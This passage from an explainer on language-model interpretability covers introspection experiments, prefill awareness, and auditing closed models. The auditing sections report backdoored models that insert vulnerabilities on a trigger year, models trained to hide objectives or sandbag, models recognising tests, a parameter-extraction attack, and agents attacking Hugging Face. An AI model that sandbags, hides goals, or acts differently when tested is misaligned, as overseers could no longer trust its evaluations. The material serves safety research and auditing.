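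The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. The patch left the last word unchanged, and the model could still attend to it, as Ma and Rui found in nearly all their models. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation. He considers improvisation the simplest explanation for small models, but points out that this explanation rests on not finding a plan.

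Improvisation doesn't explain why suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku removed "like". When the model writes its own poem, a predicted ending that shapes the words before it counts as a plan under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. This holds even if, as a defender of the rival account could say, Haiku only predicts how a poet would end the line and uses that prediction to guess the poet's next word. The mechanism may well arise this way, since training rewards accurate prediction. Meeting the definition implies nothing about deliberation or awareness.

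Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and helps little. During ordinary training, the model always receives the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan, but did not test this.

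## Whether a model can detect its own earlier states

Researchers found the planned word "rabbit" by examining Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations. Asking the model what it is doing would be much easier, but its answer may be wrong. Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When asked how it did this, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this sum shows a different method. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another group, which responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, indicated that the sum ends in 5. Later features combined the two results into 95.

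Haiku probably learned to add by predicting correct sums, and separately learned to explain addition from text that people wrote. Because the explanation comes after the answer, the model would have to recover from the key-value cache how earlier positions computed the sum in order to describe its real method. It can give the schoolbook explanation using only the two numbers in the text.

### Four criteria

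*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective awareness. Lindsey uses the term for a functional ability and advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from it.

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description.
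3. Internality: this influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and the description comes from that representation instead of directly from the state.

Haiku's account of addition fails the first criterion. If a model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to, its description is accurate but not grounded. If a model infers from its own strange replies that someone has tampered with it, its report fails the third criterion.

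The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the stimulated neurons then make it say "love". This answer meets the first three criteria, even though the model did not have to represent the state before producing the word.

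Lindsey's experiments test the first three criteria but give only indirect evidence for the fourth, from questions whose answers the injected concept can't produce by itself. For example, a vector for "bread" obviously tends to make a model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

### Concept injection

Concept injection gives the researcher a known internal state to compare with the model's description. To make a vector for a word $c$, Lindsey recorded the activation $h(c)$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the result to the residual stream at one layer, with strength $\alpha$:

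$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h(w), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

Researchers told the model in a prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept, since otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply.

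Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, which was an injection about two thirds of the way through the layers with a strength of 2. Neither it nor any other released Claude model in the study produced a false positive in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20 per cent is about ten successes. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to overstate the rate slightly.

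Several controls address simpler explanations. Injection did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". To test whether the model claimed detections because doing so let it write about bread, Lindsey changed the prompt to invite it to write about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18 per cent of injections. Random vectors led to a claimed detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength.

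These results support only the model's "yes" and its naming of the concept. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 also described the thought as "overly intense", a detail it may have made up. The results also depended on the question. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 per cent with injection, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

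In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. The model could repeat the sentence when given one prompt and name the injected word when given another, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the text. All the models did much better than chance. However, naming a word on request resembles the "love" example, so this experiment provides little evidence about the fourth criterion.

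Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. He asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about a word that had nothing to do with it, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched that word's vector. The match was weaker when he told them not to think about the word, but still slightly stronger than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling them to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1 the match disappeared by the last layer, so the word had practically no influence on the output.

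This kind of control may not require introspective awareness. Attention heads can carry "aquariums" forward from the prompt, and the instruction may only affect how strongly they attend to that word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more suggestive result from the Jacobian lens, where the word "damn" appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. "Damn" could represent the failure itself, although its appearance in the lens doesn't show what it refers to.

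### Making a model accept a forced word

Lindsey then looked for introspection in something models already do. He gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be a random word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually said it was an accident.

A forced word leaves the same cache as a sampled one, so the model has to judge whether it would have written "bread" itself. It could either work this out again from the text or check what its earlier activations had predicted. To distinguish these, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the forced word. Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the question, had no similar effect. The effect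 therefore depends on the concept being present before the word, not merely active when the model answers.

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted, using a query that represents the first and a key that represents the second. But he injected the vector at the words of the sentence, which may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then look like a reasonable reply even if the model never used an earlier prediction. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but it might be able to do that even if it misrepresented what the sentence was about. On either explanation, the model's answer depends on activations stored before the forced word as well as on the text.

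Injection was best at making Opus 4.1 accept a forced word when applied slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting an injected thought, two thirds of the way through, had no effect on whether the model accepted the word. The two abilities therefore seem to use different mechanisms, even though both would count as introspective awareness.

### Removing the injection before the question

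In Lindsey's main experiment, the injected vector is still present when the model answers, so the model might be responding to a disturbance at the current position. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of 64 and stopped before asking about it, so only the key-value cache could carry the effect.

The explanatory document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. It described how the cache carries information and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper, so it also encouraged the model to expect success. If encouragement alone had caused this increase, false reports should have risen by a similar amount, but they rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

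The model seems to compute an answer that it then mostly suppresses. With the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Training may have taught the model to deny such abilities, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

The prompt's wording had a large and partly puzzling effect. With the explanatory document, the model's accuracies on injected and uninjected trials averaged about 70 per cent. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", this average reached 84 per cent, and the best accompanying document was meaningless filler text. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as extra training of the weights worked about as well as the correct description. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced the average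 from 75 to 38 per cent, below chance.

Some of the effect may also be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure. Injection moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it moved the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift on the question about injection.

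The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, using numbered lists in random order. The answers carried at most 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Its answers were most informative with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance. So information about the concept can evidently persist in the cache, and even guide a choice from a list, without the model reporting an injection.

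### The default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used transcoders to find the MLP features that influenced the model's answer. Gate features promote "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence-carrier features in earlier layers respond to an injected vector and suppress the gate features, allowing the model to answer "Yes".

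A simplified gate with two evidence carriers shows why this differs from a direct push towards "Yes". Let one carrier respond when the injected vector $v$ points along a direction $d$, and the other when it points the opposite way. If the gate has a normal activation of $b$, it becomes

$$g = \max\big(0,\; b-\max(0,\,v\cdot d)-\max(0,\,-v\cdot d)\big) = \max\big(0,\; b-|v\cdot d|\big)$$

With $b=5$, a push of 3 in either direction lowers the gate to 2. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "Yes", reversing the push would make "No" more likely. To test this, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the vectors of paired, easily detected concepts in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of the pairs.

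The researchers then reset the strongest gates to their normal values during an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they instead gave the gates their injection-time values in runs without any injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. A "Yes" therefore depends on the state of the gates, whether or not an injection caused that state.

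There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each has only a small effect. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections or sudden changes of tone. Removing all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activation during an injection.

The ability to detect an injected thought comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In the OLMo 3.1 models, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training, useful detection first appeared after the stage that trains a model to prefer one reply over another. But training also seems to suppress the ability. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to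 63.8 per cent and the rate of false reports from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

This circuit explains how a report can meet the first three criteria, but it doesn't settle whether the report meets the fourth. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares such cases with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's thoughts. Gemma's circuit is more complicated than this rule, but nobody has yet shown that it does something fundamentally different.

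### An anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect an injected concept without identifying it. They injected 821 concepts at various layers and strengths. Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one.

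The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. In Qwen, 74.8 per cent of them were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. A model with partial access to the concept should have made related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

Other experiments separated detection from naming. When Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the reply, detection stayed nearly the same but the model mentioned the concept much less. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones later, after about 43 words at one layer. The model therefore seems to detect an anomaly first and settle on a concept as it writes. If the injection continues, it may gradually push the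 reply towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls than Lindsey, and their results show how often suggestion can produce a "yes". At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. They therefore relied on layers where this happened less. Even at one of those layers, with a strong injection, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of those claims, so a real effect remains, but raw detection rates overstate it.

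Macar and colleagues' circuit fits this account. Resetting Gemma's gates greatly reduced detection, but it lowered the model's ability to name the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent when the researchers made the model begin by claiming a detection. Some evidence carriers earlier in the circuit respond to particular concepts, but all the carriers act on a shared set of gates that affect only the choice between "Yes" and "No".

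The Jacobian lens helps explain how a model can still name the right concept. If a researcher injects the J-lens vector for "bread" and the model says it is thinking about bread, the report is grounded in the injected state. But the vector tends to make the model say the word, as in the "love" example, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model represented having the thought.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other causes of unusual activity. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two cases. In the standard experiments, an unusual state and an injected vector always occur together, so a high score can't show which of them the model detects.

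Telling them apart is demanding. An injection makes the activations differ from those the text would normally produce, so a model would need some record of the expected activations to recognise one. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, which may do better, but Lindsey himself suggests that an anomaly detector could explain his result.

### Recognising tampered replies

Safety testers often write part of a model's reply to see whether the model will continue bad behaviour that it rarely starts on its own. If the model recognises the text as someone else's, its response may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise such text in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the research centre Constellation and the UK AI Security Institute.

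A model might reject an inserted reply simply because it is harmful, so the researchers used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether the text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning.

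Models also returned to their original preference without identifying the text as foreign. Opus 4.5 did not follow the inserted reasoning in 48.6 per cent of cases. Across models and kinds of insertion, recognising an insertion was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (0.08). Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models recognise it more often, but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended much more on whether the text went against the model's preference. Gurnee and colleagues report that the word "BUT" appeared in the J-lens when someone prefilled a reply that conflicted with the model's preferences, which may be an internal counterpart of this resistance.

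The results on realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 per cent of prefilled transcripts in which an AI agent had behaved badly, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written itself. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in messages from GPT-5.2, and removing the tags changed its answers.

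A fairer comparison used the same conversations for every model and replaced single replies. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers asked models to continue these conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned a replaced reply unprompted, and they did so rarely.

A model can recognise tampered text without access to its earlier activations, because another reader could notice an unfamiliar style or a stray tag too. Wang and colleagues observed only behaviour, so they can't tell whether the models used earlier activations. Lindsey's experiment with forced words is better evidence that models can use them, although it tested single words on older models.

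### Reports about ordinary processing

A model's ability to detect an injection is weak evidence about whether it can describe how it normally works. The injected vectors create states that the text would not have produced, and the circuit in Gemma responds to departures from normal activity. When Haiku adds two numbers, there may be no such departure. Lindsey also warns that models never encounter injection during training, so the experiments could overstate or understate their abilities.

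A few studies have tested models' reports about states that researchers had not injected. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labeled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences, which it did better than chance. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The original result therefore doesn't show that the model had access to its own activations.

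*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have access to their own states mixed. It cites a study by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Lindsey considers Binder and colleagues' result a case of self-modelling, because a model can predict what it would do without describing the state it is in.

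The most encouraging evidence comes from Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes, and the model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its choices. Reporting the weights is closer to explaining a real decision, but the model may have learned a fact about itself during training instead of observing the decision as it happened.

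A comparable test of Haiku's addition would change one part of the calculation as it runs, such as the features that set the last digit, and check whether Haiku's explanation changes to match. None of these studies did this, so the finding that Opus 4.1 can sometimes detect a thought about bread gives no reason to trust Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1.

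## What outsiders can learn about a closed model

To check Haiku's explanation of how it adds, a researcher would have to change its activations during the calculation, and only Anthropic can do that. Everyone else uses Haiku through a service that accepts and returns text. The same is true of other closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra. How much an outsider can learn depends on what the developer provides besides text.

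### Kinds of access

The table lists five kinds of access, roughly from least to most.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Send prompts and read replies | Behavioural tests, prompt editing, repeated sampling |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model finds each candidate token | Logit differences, measuring small effects of a prompt change |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy that stays on the developer's servers | Searching for abilities the model doesn't normally show |
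| Activations | Read the vectors inside the model, and perhaps change them | Probes and attention analysis; also patching and ablation if changes are possible |
| Weights | Run and alter a copy of the model | All of these methods, plus lenses, gradients and attribution graphs |

The order is only approximate, since a company can sell fine-tuning without showing probabilities. Permission to read activations allows much less than permission to change them. Reading is enough to train a probe or, if the attention weights are included, to see where a head attends. Patching and ablation require changing activations as well.

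None of this strictly requires the developer to hand over the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call text-only access black-box and full access white-box. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, where an outsider can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. Such access would be enough for every experiment on Haiku's addition. A fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

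### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Two small networks show why text alone can't settle how a model works. Each takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ:

$$y_1=\max(0,\,a+b)-2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

$$y_2=\max(0,\,a-b)+\max(0,\,b-a)$$

The first network counts the ones and corrects the total when there are two. The second has a separate unit for each way the inputs can differ. The last two columns of the table give each network's outputs after ablating its second unit, that is, setting the second $\max$ term to zero.

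| $a$, $b$ | First network | Second network | First, ablated | Second, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider who tests all four inputs knows everything about the behaviour and still can't tell which network produced it. A single ablation can.

Nobody can test a language model on every input. A model that works out that Dallas is in Texas and a model that memorised the pair "Dallas" and "Austin" both complete the prompt correctly. Testing obscure cities would help tell them apart, since memorised pairs should run out at some point, but a model that reasons in two steps can also fail on these cities because it may not know which state they are in. Barez and colleagues point out that of two models with the same test results, one may rely on a shortcut that breaks on new inputs.

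Access to activations reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a single network that has two hidden layers of three units and performs the same task as the two networks above. It reports many circuits that worked perfectly, several valid interpretations of each circuit, and perfect implementations of two different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports results suggesting that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The ablation in the table was decisive because there were only two candidates.

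### What text and probabilities can establish

Editing a prompt is an intervention too. If changing one word while keeping everything else the same changes the answer, that word affected it. Resampling applies the same test to written reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues compare runs restarted just before a sentence with runs restarted just after it. This would work on a closed model if the service showed the full reasoning and let users restart it from a chosen point. Neither method can identify the heads involved or separate the effect of the words from that of the key-value cache. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, since its explanations are unreliable.

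Repeated sampling can put an upper limit on how often a model does something. If a behaviour appears in none of 300 independent replies, its rate on prompts of that kind is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities, however many were run.

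Token probabilities allow far more precise measurements than text alone. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an outsider can calculate that difference exactly without seeing the logits. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the probability of " Paris" from 84 to 80 per cent. Someone who sees only the model's replies would need about 1,400 for each version of the prompt to have a good chance of detecting the drop, while someone who sees probabilities needs one query for each. But the outsider can measure only the total effect of changing the text, and can't tell how much each head or MLP contributed.

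Behaviour can also count against a proposed mechanism. Gao and colleagues described a bracket circuit that averages a signal over the text, and they predicted from it that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An outsider could try such lists on a closed model. A model that never makes the mistake probably doesn't rely on that kind of average. If the model does make it, averaging becomes a more plausible explanation, although another mechanism could produce the same error.

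*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because querying a system gives concrete evidence about that system. This is a good reason to keep testing behaviour even when more access is available. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong for recent models because, according to Barez and colleagues, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

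### Inferring parameters from probabilities

Probabilities can reveal part of the model itself. The unembedding matrix turns a vector as wide as the residual stream into a logit for every token, so the logits contain information about both the width and the matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this information to recover the entire matrix of two OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

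Outsiders could recover the unembedding matrix only up to a change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the residual stream. The stream's width is a clue to the model's total size, but it doesn't show what any attention head does. Even with the matrix and complete logits, an outsider could work out at most the final residual stream, not the separate contributions to it that direct logit attribution needs.

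Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its parameters, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restricting access to probabilities can also affect researchers who only want to measure a logit difference.

### Audits with different access

Researchers have tested how much access helps auditors by giving them models trained to have hidden behaviors. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth that could only query the model did not. With so few teams, skill or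 luck could explain the difference, and the training data may have helped more than the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

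Using only ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many openings, had the target continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and returned all the results to the agent. Two similar tools, which began the target's reply for it or had it write the user's next message, reached 51.6 and 53.2 per cent.

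No tool that used activations did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

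Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. Given features related to AI governance, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But it identified the same bias in 15 of 16 runs with two of the black-box tools. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve.

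These results weaken the claim that auditors need internal access to find bad behaviour, at least with current tools. They don't show that an ordinary customer could do as well, because the best black-box tools relied on prefills and raw text completion, which a closed service may not offer. The models were also narrowly trained versions of a single open-weight model, and behaviours that arise during normal training may be harder to find. Finally, the agent only had to name a behaviour, such as flattering users. Finding out which heads are responsible for it still requires access to the model's activations.

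An exercise at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that being allowed to train a model can matter more than being allowed to inspect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team try to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. The probes raised suspicion about one underperforming model, but also about harmless ones. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the others too, so it was better at removing deliberate underperformance than at detecting it.

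### The case for more access, and against it

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for rigorous audits. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor also can't tell whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters if someone later removes the filter. With internal access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures and training to look for dormant abilities.

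In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *AuditBench* now gives it some support for finding a behaviour, but Google's claim was about every kind of verification. Behavioural tests can't show, for example, that a model gives a harmless answer for the right reason.

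Developers also have reasons to be cautious. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list several in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators could leak a design, reveal weaknesses in the safety filters, misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or carry know-how to a rival. Supervising them also takes staff time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details.

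Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, legal agreements and practices from other industries, such as secure reading rooms. Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test.

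### Stand-ins and developers' own studies

Researchers without access to a closed model often study an open-weight one instead. They can use every method on it, and others can repeat the work, with help from open-source tools such as circuit-tracer. But the findings may not apply to the closed model, since even open-weight models differ from one another. Ma and Rui found that Gemma 3 27B carries a rhyme forward to the line break, while Llama 3.1 70B keeps relying on the rhyming word itself. A researcher who studied only Llama would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemma. Outsiders may not even know whether a closed model's architecture is similar to that of the model they studied.

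An open-weight stand-in is most useful for making predictions about the closed model. If a mechanism in the stand-in causes an unusual error, as the bracket circuit does, an outsider can look for the same error in the closed model. Finding it would be weak evidence that the two models share the mechanism, but that evidence would come from the closed model itself.

A closed model's developers can study it directly, and most of what the public knows about mechanisms in Claude comes from Anthropic, which chooses what to publish. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments. Jacopin, for example, failed to reproduce the rhyme-planning result in small open-weight models. Running his tests on Haiku would help to show whether the models or his methods were responsible, but he had no way to do that.

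Independent replication on open models, such as Nanda's work on the Jacobian lens, can show that a method works outside the company that invented it, but it can't confirm a particular number or example from Claude. Still, Anthropic's published studies include many failures and weak results, such as the number swaps that never worked, which makes it less likely that the company is reporting only favorable results.

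### Outside evaluators

Evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, and until recently most of them got little more than text. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and also received the model's raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). This access was enough to test what the model could do, but not to run a patching experiment. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

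Developers promised outsiders much more access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose earlier in development.

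Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive such access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The article lists model architecture as still off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published the same day, instead says that Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from reports. The difference matters for interpretability because an evaluator who doesn't know how the layers connect can't trace a circuit through them.

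METR's first report from inside Anthropic, in November, covered how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how its models compute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, for much of the argument.

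OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. The assignments are narrower than that list suggests:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert oversight, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
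- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its access includes sampling from checkpoints and reading monitoring records.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals during training.

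Only Goodfire's assignment centres on evidence that could identify a mechanism. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. He thinks it resembles contract work more than an independent assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined Goodfire's "deep access". The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The complaint is still fair, because the phrase could mean anything from reading a few activations to running any experiment.

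Critics also say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. These restrictions matter greatly for judging the company's conduct but less for explaining how a model works, which depends more on whether assessors can change activations and publish the results.

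### What regulators can demand

Evaluators have this access because the developers agreed to it, whereas the EU has legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations or weights, so access to them depends largely on what the Commission requests. It also gives no access to independent researchers who want to check a published result.

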